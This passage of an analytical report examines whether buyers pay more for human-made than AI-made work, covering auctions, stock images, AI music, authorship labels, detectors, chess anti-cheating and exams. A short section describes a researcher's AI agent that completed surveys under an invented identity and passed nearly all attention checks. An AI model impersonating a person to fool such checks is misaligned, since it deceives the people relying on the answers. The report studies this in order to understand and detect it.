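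Exclusivity could explain why the art prints produced a premium when the games and the story did not. People played the games for a minute without owning them, and any number of people could read the same story ending. But ownership alone probably isn't enough to produce a premium. Lane, Pickard and Walker had already auctioned human-made and AI-generated pictures in a laboratory. According to their plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2024), they chose pictures that people could not tell apart. The subtitle of their 2025 paper gives the result as "Consumer indifference between human and AI production".

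A buyer who takes a print home may therefore not care much who made it unless she also believes nobody else can have the same one. That reading fits both sets of auctions, but it rests on comparing experiments that used different pictures and different bidders. Imas also gives no sample size or margin of error for the 44% and 21%, so the exact gap between them is uncertain.

If people pay more for human art because it is exclusive, that premium is a poor guide to the demand for human judgment elsewhere. The buyer of a unique print pays for rarity, which a human artist makes believable, but people don't value a mortgage decision for being rare. Imas expects rising incomes to extend the demand seen for human art to teachers, nurses and therapists, whose attention is scarce. But a patient who wants her therapist's full attention doesn't want other patients to go without it, so the print auctions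 don't measure what she would pay for that attention.

### How much AI spoils human work

Few people will do creative or professional work without any AI, so it matters whether using some AI makes the work less appealing. Imas says that the "mere involvement of AI" made art prints feel less exclusive. Horton and colleagues found that people valued art made by a person with AI's help less than art by a person alone, but more than art by AI alone, so the AI-assisted work kept part of the premium for human-made art.

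People who had first looked at art made by AI alone also gave the human more credit for a work made jointly with AI. An illustrator who uses AI might therefore benefit from displaying her pictures next to ones that AI made alone.

This contamination effect could also explain the result with the games, because AI had coded all of them. The label on a human-designed game said it came from "another participant who worked with an AI", so buyers could not choose a game made without AI. They may not have cared whether a person designed the game, or they may have valued human work only when AI had not touched it. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities without a third group of games that people had coded by hand, which most of the participants could not have made.

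Either possibility is bad for a designer who works with AI. If buyers don't care, she earns no premium. If they pay extra only for work made without AI, she has to stop using AI to earn the premium, and then compete with games that an AI made in a few minutes.

Contamination also means sellers can lose money by disclosing that they used AI. Suppose an illustrator can sell a drawing for $100 as her own work, or for $70 if she mentions that AI tidied up the lines (these prices are invented). She loses $30 by telling the truth, and her customers probably can't find out if she doesn't. A strict preference for work untouched by AI could therefore lead sellers to hide their use of AI instead of reducing it.

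The experiments don't establish how much AI help buyers will tolerate. Buyers might well accept AI that checks spelling and object to AI that writes the text, but a label such as "made with AI" covers both.

### Other differences between the experiments

People may claim to value human work but stop valuing it when they have to pay, which would explain some of the conflict. This fits the contrast between Horton's 62% and the 1% difference in offers for the story's ending, as well as the results of the games and the laboratory auctions. But Mandel and Imas found their effect in bids for art, so a preference for human work can sometimes affect what people offer.

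There is also some evidence from donations. In a study that Columbia Business School describes, people looked at art showing human hardship, such as the survivors of natural disasters. Those who thought AI had made the art felt less empathy for the people shown and, in some cases, were less likely to donate. These were donations, not payments for the art, so a charity might lose donations by using AI pictures even if nobody would pay more for a poster by a human artist.

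The type of product may also matter. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment in which people choosing glasses preferred machine-made lenses, which they expected to be more precise, but overwhelmingly preferred human-made frames. Both have to work, but frames also express something about the wearer. A pop song is perhaps more like a frame in this respect than a game that someone plays for a minute.

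This explanation is limited. Short stories and pictures are expressive too, yet the story's label hardly changed what readers paid, and bidders in the laboratory auctions were indifferent. In the glasses experiment, the options cost the same. A customer may prefer a craftsman's frames at equal prices but refuse to pay an extra dollar for them, so the experiment shows which products people want humans to make, but not whether they will pay more for them.

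Some experiments may also have made the label too easy to ignore. Horton and colleagues found a larger gap between human and AI art when people compared the two directly, but Abel and Johnson's readers saw only one story, with one label. Those readers might have thought harder about the author in a shop that stocked both human and AI stories. The lack of a direct comparison can't explain the result with the games, though, because many of those buyers priced human-designed and AI-designed games one after the other.

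Exclusivity and contamination seem the most promising explanations, because each accounts for the difference between the art prints and the games without assuming that either result is a mistake. To test them directly, researchers could auction prints made by an artist alone, by an artist with AI, and by AI alone to the same bidders, selling each kind both as a single copy and as one of many. Adding a game that only one buyer could ever own would show whether the results apply beyond art.

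### Paying for a belief

Most of these experiments change a product's label but not the product, so they measure what buyers will pay for a belief about where it came from. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, even if readers had offered a large premium for Jason Brown's prose, they would have been paying for text that GPT-4 wrote.

A seller may not need to lie to earn such a premium. According to *Beauty Is Human*, people tend to assume that a person made the works they like. Listeners who like an AI's unlabelled songs may therefore credit musicians who don't exist. Buyers of unlabelled games couldn't tell the difference either. They put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59% when an AI had designed it and 58% when a person had.

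Buyers can therefore pay a premium for human work only if they can tell which products people made. Even then, they can't judge from the label how much thought went into a product. A painter can truthfully call a picture handmade whether she spent a month deciding what to paint or copied her bestselling harbour scene for the fiftieth time.

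## Market evidence: sales, labels and checks of human origin

Since December 2022, buyers in at least one large market have been choosing between human and AI work. That month, a major seller of stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license, began to accept pictures made with AI. Artists had to label anything they made even partly with AI, and buyers could see the labels. Both kinds of picture cost the same.

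### Human and AI pictures side by side

The platform still banned AI from pictures of real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used this ban to estimate AI's effect on the market. They compared changes in the results for searches such as "tennis ball", where artists could sell AI pictures, with changes for searches such as "Starbucks", where they mostly couldn't.

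*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026) provides the newest estimates. The number of new images rose by 136% and total sales by 82%, but sales of images made without AI fell by 28%, and the number of artists producing them fell by 29%. If these figures are right, the platform sold 182 pictures for every 100 it would otherwise have sold. Of those 182, 72 were made without AI, so AI pictures made up about 60% of sales. The 2025 version of the study estimated that total sales rose by only 39%, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but both versions found that the market grew while human work declined.

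This is discouraging for anyone who hopes honest labels will protect human artists, but these buyers probably had little reason to care who made the picture. They wanted a picture of a tennis ball to put next to some text.

Human work held up better when the subject was a person. Goldberg and Lam suggest a legal reason. An artist selling a picture of a recognisable person needs that person's signed release, which may be harder to get for an AI-generated face. They also think labels may have helped human and AI work coexist, but they can't test this because every AI picture had to carry a label.

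The study also cannot show whether anyone would pay extra for human work, because a buyer who valued a photographer's picture of a tennis ball at twice the price of an AI one had no way to pay more for it.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied a Chinese platform where customers commission art and prices could change. After a leak made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce, their average price fell by 64% compared with other styles, while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. (These figures can't all describe the same average order, since 121% more orders at a 64% lower price would cut revenue by about 20%.) Established artists kept most of the market and gained the most from AI, so they did not have to do all the work themselves to keep their customers.

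Artists also lost attention on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing illustrations. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that viewers there bookmarked fewer illustrations after AI arrived. Illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most. Illustrators more exposed to AI also avoided the tags that AI pictures used and drew from a wider range of games and stories. Goldberg found a similar move into niches. Human artists can survive in niches as long as AI users stay out of them, but that is different from earning a premium for being human.

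### Music that few people play

The French streaming service Deezer uses its own software to detect AI music. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters typically upload tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. If AI music makes up 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, only 0.3% of all streams are real people listening to AI music.

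Low play counts for AI tracks on Deezer are weak evidence that listeners don't want AI music. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations and playlists, so its users rarely come across one unless they search for it. New tracks by unknown human musicians also get few plays, even though they can be recommended.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from rival platforms in October 2026, and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. In the eight-country survey, 74% of people who stream music thought they had none. Many listeners have probably saved AI music without realising it, although the two figures come from different groups and one track in a large library isn't much.

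The survey also found that 41% of people who stream music would like to filter out fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer plans to offer a switch for this before the end of 2026, and the share of users who turn it on will be better evidence than the survey. That share still won't show how much they would pay to avoid these tracks, because the switch will be free.

### What a "human authored" label covers

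Readers who want books written by people can look for a logo. The Authors Guild runs the American scheme, *Human Authored Certification*, for books whose text was written by a person rather than AI. The Society of Authors runs a British version, and a Canadian one opened in November 2026.

The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* relies on a legal declaration in which the author affirms that the text is her own intellectual creation and the product of her skill, labour and judgment. According to the union's *Frequently Asked Questions*, she alone decides whether her book qualifies, and the union won't advise her on doubtful cases.

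A writer seeking the label may use AI for spelling, grammar, research, brainstorming, outlining and anything else that doesn't generate text. A crime writer could plausibly qualify if she asked a chatbot for the murderer, the motive and the twist but wrote every sentence herself, while a writer who spent ten years working out her plot and then had AI turn it into prose would not. The label depends mainly on who wrote the words, which may suit readers who buy novels for the sentences, but much of the thinking in a novel happens before anyone writes them.

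The Canadian label also covers only the text, so a certified book can have an AI-generated cover. Even people who insist on a human cover may not get one. The publisher Tor withdrew the cover of Ilona Andrews's *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* after finding that it involved generative AI, which the contracts with both the author and the artist banned. Two artists had warned about it in Instagram comments, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026), which comes from a company that sells AI writing software.

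Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a stricter scheme, in which publishers first answer a questionnaire about how they use AI. Reviewers then examine, for each book, accounts of how the author created it, the manuscript's history, and what the organisation calls "signature analysis", presumably a check of the writing style. This requires more than a promise, but the organisation describes the review as short, and its members are the publishers whose books it certifies. The best test of the reviewers would be to send them a few machine-written manuscripts with invented histories and count how many they reject.

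Austrian publishers told the news agency APA that a blanket AI-free label was unworkable, and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). A label for a whole book would have to cover the translation, editing and cover art, and one freelancer's undisclosed use of AI would make it false. With a contract, the publisher can ask each contributor separately and has a claim against anyone who lies. But readers don't see the contract, so it doesn't help them choose between two novels in a shop.

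### Labels that rest on trust

Critics often ask how anyone will know that authors are telling the truth. John Degen, who worked on the Canadian label, responds in The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026). He has years of drafts that could support his own declaration, but he says it "is not about proof. It's about a promise" to the reader. Nearly a hundred authors had registered by the morning after the launch.

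Cynthia Zhu, who co-founded an AI music company, argues in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) that "human-first" labels in music can't yet be verified. Organic food has inspectors and "Made in Italy" has customs law, but a "human-first" label rests on the artist's word. That word becomes unreliable once it helps sell records, because artists then have a reason to lie. This lemons problem gets worse as the label succeeds.

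Zhu wants a neutral body to define the terms, and musicians to declare how they used AI when they upload a track to a distributor. A musician who lied would break a contract, and the distributor could close the account. She doesn't propose inspectors, which would cost too much. The stock image platform already works this way. If it catches an artist mislabelling a picture, it suspends the account and removes all of that artist's images. Lying also gains an artist little, because every picture sells at the same price. In terms of the earlier model of faking, the platform combines a heavy penalty with a small reward, and few markets in human work have both.

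Degen is right that a promise can be worth something without proof. Most writers are probably honest, and a novelist with loyal readers has a lot to lose by deceiving them. But those readers would have trusted her without a logo. The logo would be most useful on a first novel by an unknown author, but that is also where readers have the least reason to believe a promise.

Unlike every other method, a declaration can cover anything the author knows, including who thought of the plot, but it is evidence only that she was willing to sign it.

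There seem to be no sales figures showing that any of these labels raises prices or attracts buyers. Zhu quotes a writer who believes that musicians who advertise their human work are "gaining ground", but gives no numbers. Registrations aren't evidence of demand either, because authors can sign up out of principle. A large online bookshop could test a label's effect on sales fairly easily by showing the logo to a random half of its visitors and comparing the results.

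### Detectors and the withdrawal of *Shy Girl*

Early AI detectors often labelled human writing as AI-written. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61% of the essays. Newer ones are much better. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested, Pangram, which flagged the ICLR peer reviews, almost never labelled longer human-written passages as AI-written.

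Deezer says it filters out 99.9% of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). If so, about 90 of the 90,000 AI tracks it receives each day get through. That figure doesn't cover human-made music wrongly labelled as AI. If people also upload 90,000 tracks of their own that day, an error rate of one in a thousand would mislabel 90 of them, and their musicians may lose listeners.

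As with those peer reviews, even an accurate detector can't show who did the thinking in the best-known case in publishing, Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*. Ballard self-published the book in February 2025, and Hachette's British arm reissued it that autumn. For months, readers complained about the prose and suspected AI. Pangram's detector rated it 78% AI-generated, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*.

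In March 2026, The New York Times showed Hachette evidence that AI had written much of the horror novel *Shy Girl*. Hachette cancelled the American edition a day later (The Washington Times, 2026). It also discontinued the British edition, which had sold about 1,800 print copies (Newswav). Hachette had concluded after its own investigation that large parts of the text were AI-generated, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*.

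Ballard told the Times that the writing was hers and that a friend who edited the book had used AI without telling her (Publishers Weekly, 2026). If her account is true, she may have done much of the thinking in the book even though a detector correctly rates its text as mostly machine-written.

Hachette already asked authors to disclose whether they used AI, as countercraft notes in *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, but the novel it later canceled still reached shops. Readers and a newspaper detected the AI use, and they looked into it because the book was popular. The publishing consultant Thad McIlroy finds it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette knew about the online discussion, since publishers usually buy self-published books because people are talking about them.

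The penalty was severe for an author with a reputation to protect, but it would be much lighter for Coral Hart. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), Hart says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, and she advises other authors not to disclose their use of it. If readers exposed one pen name, she could still publish under the other twenty. Exposure therefore deters ambitious authors more than people who produce books in bulk, although the bulk producers publish far more machine text.

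Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that limits on AI tend to reflect a publisher's market position more than purely ethical principle. If she is right, Hachette expected buyers to mind the use of AI, which is weak evidence that human authorship has commercial value. But Wall (2026) suggests in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* that copyright could also explain the decision, because American law doesn't protect text that AI wrote.

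Copyright worries also led the Macmillan imprint Minotaur to cancel a far larger deal, a $2.4 million contract for an unpublished novel by Jerry Valade. Detectors had raised suspicions that the publisher could not resolve, according to the OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Suspicion without proof was enough for a publisher about to spend millions, so even a small rate of false alarms could ruin an honest writer.

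### Drafts, concerts and iris scans

Writers accused of using AI often offer to show how they worked. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denies using AI to write her novel *Wild Horse Country* and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research as evidence, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Ilona Andrews now plans to request project files for all commissioned art.

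Records like these can be evidence of thinking as well as of making. A finished novel contains only the choices that survived, but a set of drafts might include a character who dies in the second version and lives in the third, with a note in the margin explaining why. However, such records are easier to fake than they used to be. A language model can turn a polished chapter into three clumsier "early versions", and software can type a finished text into a document at human speed, with pauses and corrections. An author who sends her publisher a draft every few months is more convincing than one who produces them all after an accusation. An editor could also ask the author about the changes in person.

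Writers who haven't used AI may be unable to prove it. Thélyson Orélien's prize-winning novel *C'était ça ou mourir* lost its place in contention for France's Prix Goncourt in October 2026 over allegations of AI use and separate claims of plagiarism. Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reports that he then gave up compiling evidence that he hadn't used AI. That is weak evidence that he had used it, because an honest writer who deletes old drafts would be in the same position. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that Boréal, his publisher, dropped him after an outside analysis found traces of AI in the metadata of some files, but it could not establish how he had used AI and said there might never be a definitive answer. The traces are evidence that AI software was used on a file at some point, but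 it could have been used to write a chapter or only to check spelling.

Musicians can prove themselves more easily, by playing in front of people. A concert shows that a person is present and usually that she is making the sound, though singers can mime. In 1989, a recording skipped while the pop duo Milli Vanilli were performing, and the next year their producer admitted that neither had sung on their records. A pianist who plays live may still be playing a piece that AI composed. Improvising on a tune that someone in the audience has just hummed is much better evidence that the musical ideas are hers.

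Some companies offer proof of personhood, a way to show that an online account belongs to a real and unique person. The best-known provider is World, which Sam Altman co-founded. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. The scan is good evidence that a person was present when she registered, but it doesn't show who wrote the text she posts afterwards, and she can lend her account to someone else.

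Proof of personhood could still help with disposable names. If a bookshop privately linked every pen name to one verified person, it could ban that person for lying about AI, and she couldn't come back under another name. A streaming service could limit royalties to plays by verified people, which would make bots much less profitable. Both checks would discourage fraud without showing who did any thinking.

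### Buyers who need human answers

Researchers and AI companies pay people online to answer surveys, label data and write text. Unlike most customers, they often need a human answer even if an AI could write a better one. For example, a pollster who wants to know how people will vote can't use a well-argued opinion that no voter holds.

In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes and trained a detector on AI summaries, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study had only 44 workers, and chatbots are especially suited to summarising, so the estimate is weak evidence about other tasks. A larger follow-up estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when they had no instructions about AI. Asking them not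 to use one, and disabling copy and paste to make it harder, cut that share roughly in half.

The follow-up also found that summaries contained less of the essential information when the researchers asked people not to use AI. A customer who judges the work by its quality would therefore choose the workers who used AI despite being asked not to.

Surveys are affected too. Simone Zhang and colleagues found that 34% of participants recruited through Prolific, a platform widely used by social scientists, said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. The true figure could be higher, since people may be reluctant to admit this. But the 34% is a share of participants, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote a third of all answers.

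These estimates all concern people who took a shortcut. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could complete whole surveys without a person, while keeping up an invented identity. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are meant to catch bored people with instructions such as "choose 'strongly disagree' to show that you are reading". Planted errors work as a check on reviewers because careless people miss them, but a survey buyer needs a test that careless people pass and an AI fails. Westwood also tried questions that are easy for an AI and nearly impossible for a person, but the agent answered as a person who didn't know would. It cost about five cents per survey, while a human respondent might earn $1.50.

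Platforms have responded with several of the methods that publishers and musicians use. Prolific checks participants' identity documents against a photo of their face, as evidence that a real person opened the account. It also offers researchers a tool that looks for suspicious behaviour, such as pasting in text, while someone answers a written question. This provides evidence about who typed the answer, but a participant can still type out a chatbot's opinion from her phone.

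Disabling copy and paste may have made such a difference because many people won't go to the extra trouble for $1.50. It won't deter an account holder whose agent controls the whole computer, because she can pass the identity check herself and leave the typing to the agent.

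## Contests, exams and hobbies that reward unaided skill

Chess organisers have to stop players from getting help from their phones, which can find better moves than anyone in the room. They have had a long time to work on this. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 in 2006 to Deep Fritz, a program that anyone could buy. No world champion has since played a serious match on equal terms against a leading chess program.

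### Chess after the engines

People follow chess for more than the best possible moves. Engines now play better than humans, but their championships attract only a small audience, while human chess has grown enormously. The website Chess.com had one million members in 2010, according to its page *Chess Stats*, and 250 million by early 2026, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026).

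Membership figures include people who signed up once and never returned, so daily active users are a better measure. The company's *The Board Report* (2026) gives an average of 9.7 million a day in the first quarter of 2026, 18% more than a year earlier. On one day in February 2026, people played 23 million games against other people on the site, according to *State of Chess* (2026).

Lockdowns, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and popular streamers all brought new players to chess. Engines contributed little to this growth, but it shows that a hobby can thrive long after machines have become better at it.

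Engines have also made chess easier to watch. The 2026 world championship match, between Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov, began in Geneva in late November. The official broadcast shows viewers an AI's prediction of the next move and each player's chances of winning, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). A beginner can therefore know before Gukesh does that he has a winning move, and the suspense lies in whether he will find it. This is an unusually clear case of intrinsic demand, because viewers watch the players decide even though the better answer is already on their screens.

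However, this demand supports few careers, and amateurs playing for pleasure do nearly all the thinking in chess. The 2026 Grand Chess Tour, a series of six elite tournaments, had a total prize fund of $2 million, and its top earner, R Praggnanandhaa, won a fifth of it. Most of Chess.com's users seem to prefer playing to watching. They watched 3.9 million hours of its broadcasts in the first quarter of 2026, or about 16 seconds a day for each active user.

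### The team that nobody watched

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult an engine. In 1998, he drew such a match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With engines doing the calculation for both players, Kasparov lost much of his advantage.

For some years, a person working with a chess engine was stronger than either alone. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were better at deciding which positions to examine and which engine to trust. But the main series of these tournaments ended in 2008, and as engines improved, people had less to add. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, still has a world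 championship, but most of its games are draws.

The audience for human chess did not follow the players into this new form, even in the years when a person clearly made the engine stronger. This was partly because the games were long and full of moves that few viewers could understand. Spectators also couldn't tell whose idea a brilliant move was, so they didn't know whom to admire.

The demand for unaided skill is a reason to doubt that status will protect the human part of a merged mind. Chess fans pay to see a person play without an engine, and would presumably regard a player with an engine in her head as a cheat. Chess is a much weaker guide to business, where customers judge a human-AI team by its results and don't need to enjoy watching it work.

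### Catching players who use an engine

Chess organisers compare a player's moves with an engine's. Chess.com made 18.8 million such comparisons in September and October 2017 and banned 7,062 accounts for cheating (*September-October 2017 Anti-Abuse Report* (2017)). In March 2026, it closed about 130,000 accounts for breaking its fair play rules, including 18 that belonged to players with official titles such as grandmaster (*Fair Play Update* (2026)). It closed about 412,000 accounts for this reason in the first quarter of that year.

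These are small shares of a very large site. Chess.com's *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month* puts monthly account closures at 0.3% of active users and the site's anti-cheating team at 30 people. At March's rate, each team member would have had to close about 200 accounts every working day, so software must be doing most of the anti-cheating work.

Strong players often choose the engine's move without help, so a test for cheating has to measure whether a player matched the engine more often than expected for someone of that strength. As an invented example, suppose a grandmaster normally finds the engine's first choice in half of all difficult positions. Over 100 such positions, she should match it about 50 times, give or take five. An honest player of her strength would match it 65 or more times in only about one of every 570 tests.

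That evidence is weaker than it sounds because there are so many players. Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly prize event for titled players, had 4,340 participants in the year to March 2024. If the site had tested each of them once, about eight honest players would have looked this suspicious by chance.

The site's own figures also show that a good result proves little about cheating. According to TarjeiJS, in *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, 674 of those participants had overperformed at least once, and the site eventually closed 3.6% of their accounts for cheating in the event. It closed 0.7% of accounts among the 3,666 who never overperformed. That makes about 24 cheats in the first group and 26 in the second, so roughly half of the players it caught had never overperformed.

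A careful cheat can easily stay below the detection threshold. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, has said that a hint or two in a game would make him almost invincible, even if it told him only when to think hard. Such a hint would leave almost no trace in the statistics, because Carlsen would still find the move himself.

Organisers of in-person chess tournaments try to keep hints from reaching players. They ban phones, scan players with metal detectors and sometimes look for radio signals. Many also delay the broadcast, often by 15 minutes, so that an accomplice at home with an engine is analysing a position the players have already left. In 2019, the grandmaster Igors Rausis was photographed with a phone in a tournament toilet and admitted cheating. This settled the case far more quickly than analysing his moves could have.

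Chess.com has tried to bring the same conditions into players' homes. Since September 2025, everyone in its prize events has had to use Proctor, a program that watches them through two cameras, listens to them and shows the company what is running on their computers. *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*, the company's own account, reports that closures for cheating in prize events fell by half. Chess.com had closed six accounts over violations seen through the program, typically for playing under someone else's name or getting help from a person nearby. All six violations were on video, so the cases didn't depend on statistical evidence.

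Fewer players are being caught cheating, which is encouraging, but the figures would also improve if cheats hid their devices better.

Using statistics without such evidence can do damage. In July 2026, the International Chess Federation (FIDE) banned Kramnik from its competitions for two years, with the second year suspended. FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026) found that he had publicly linked named players to cheating using a method that nobody had validated. Experts had advised that accuracy scores and performance ratings were unreliable as proof. One of the players, David Navara, said he had lost sleep and 68 rating points because of the accusations. Kramnik denied that publishing statistics amounted to an accusation, and the panel's chairman agreed with him on that point.

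Despite these faults, chess organisers check for human thinking far more seriously than the insurers, banks and publishers in earlier sections do. They have more reason to, because they lose their whole product if the audience stops believing that the players are thinking, while a health insurer can still sell insurance if its doctors stop thinking.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Computers overtook humans suddenly at Go, a board game older and more complex than chess. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired three years later, explaining that even if he became the world's best player, there would be an entity he could not defeat.

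Most professional Go players carried on after AlphaGo and got better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that no professional had made in the same position before, and these new moves got better.

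AI has probably sharpened players' judgment to some extent, but the measure of quality here is agreement with an AI, so a player who memorises an AI's favourite opening will score well without understanding it. In a separate study of about 750,000 professional moves, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest early in the game. They explained this by the uncertainty of that stage, where there is most to learn, but it is also where memorising is easiest.

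Contests can keep AI out of the playing hall but not out of the months of preparation beforehand. A chess grandmaster may play her first 20 moves from memory, having prepared them with an engine at home. Some elite tournaments now shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 960 starting positions and makes most of that memorisation useless. Organisers would have no reason to do this if they only wanted good moves.

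### Two hobbies that AI disrupted

Video game decompilation had a devoted following too, but it did much worse than chess in 2026. Hobbyists reconstruct the source code of a finished game so that they can run it on new machines, modify it or look for glitches. A moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, which hosted tools for these projects and tracked their progress, announced it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the site's pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, as writing that AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation".

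Historical codebreaking changed just as quickly. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, and people using AI have cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an AI engineer who knew very little about codes or the period, used GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Another codebreaker told Tomokiyo they felt "useless."

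One possible explanation is that chess players can always start a new game, whereas a cipher stays solved. That fits the codebreakers quite well. Much of their satisfaction came from being first, and only one person can be the first to read Napoleon's letter. The supply of famous unread letters is also limited, although Tomokiyo expects some hard ones to stay unread for years because AI has too little related material to work with.

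But the explanation can't be complete. Thousands of people solve the same crossword every morning, knowing that its setter already has the answers. Decompilation fits the explanation even less well, since plenty of games are left and a volunteer can still reconstruct one by hand after an AI has done it. Encounter complained mostly about other people. Human-led projects could no longer be identified on the site. Opportunists copied half-finished human work, had AI complete it and released barely working versions. A progress bar that once recorded months of effort had become "a hollow numbers game" for anyone willing to pay for computing.

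Two other differences from chess seem more important. First, decompilation and codebreaking produce something useful. A gamer who wants an old favourite to run on a new computer doesn't mind who rebuilt the code, and a historian wants to know what the letter says, so AI is an improvement for both. Chess moves have no use outside the game, so nobody outside the contest gains when a machine supplies them. Second, these hobbyists worked at home, at their own pace, and shared files over the internet, so they had no playing hall from which to exclude AI.

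If this is right, the hobbies could survive as contests. An organiser could give 20 people the same small program or newly invented cipher and put them in a room without phones for three hours. Some would enjoy it, but they would lose the pleasure of contributing to something other people wanted, which was probably the main reason many volunteers took part.

### Exams and interviews

AI has led many schools and universities to return to supervised, in-person exams. In a 2024 study at the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written answers to take-home exams under the names of 33 invented students. Markers failed to notice 94% of them, and gave them better grades on average than real students received. At the University of California, Berkeley, sales of blue books, the paper booklets American students use for handwritten exams, rose by about 80% over two academic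 years. ACCA, a global body for accountants, decided to end most remote exams from March 2026 because it could no longer keep up with cheating.

Handwritten work shows little about a student's own ability unless it is supervised, since a student can copy out a chatbot's essay by hand. Oral exams go further, because the examiner can ask why a student chose one argument over another, but they take up a lot of the examiner's time. In late 2025 Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches at New York University, avoided this problem by having an AI voice agent question his 36 students about their own projects, at a cost of about 42 cents each. Most found it stressful. Using AI as the examiner is consistent with testing whether students have thought for themselves.

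Google brought back in-person interviews in 2025 after candidates for programming jobs began getting answers from AI during video calls. At about the same time, Meta tried letting some candidates use AI in their coding tests, on the grounds that they would use it at work.

Meta's reasoning shows why employers are less dependable supporters of unaided skill than chess fans are. Employers have a reason to test people without AI only as long as the results predict how well those people will do the job with it. Universities have a better reason to keep testing unaided skill, because a student who can't write an argument without help may also be unable to tell when a chatbot has written a bad one.

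### When the cover letter stopped working

Cover letters show what happens when nobody can supervise the writing. On Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs, an employer may get 60 applications within minutes, the economist Anaïs Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. A letter tailored to the job used to stand out, because writing one took time and showed that the applicant had read the advert.

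In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score how closely each application on the site was tailored to its job. Employers would pay considerably more for a worker with a well-tailored letter before applicants had such models, but not afterwards. The letters no longer worked as a signal in Spence's sense, because weak applicants could now produce them as easily as strong applicants could.

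Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if letters revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and real letters may still reveal a little about ability.

A second study of Freelancer.com, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), supports the basic finding with a different method. It compares changes among workers who had access to the site's own letter-writing tool with changes among those who didn't. Access led to better-tailored letters and more replies from employers, and people who had written poorly before improved the most. But the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 51% overall, even though only a minority of applications used the tool. Employers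 relied more on workers' past reviews, which is sensible but puts talented newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no reviews.

The economist Bo Cowgill argues in the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can sometimes make writing a clearer signal of skill, which could happen if the most able people are also the best at using it. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on excellent letters that people had written themselves. Those recruiters would have paid attention to unaided skill if they could have identified it, as they could in a supervised room but not through a website.

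### Thinking that decides nothing else

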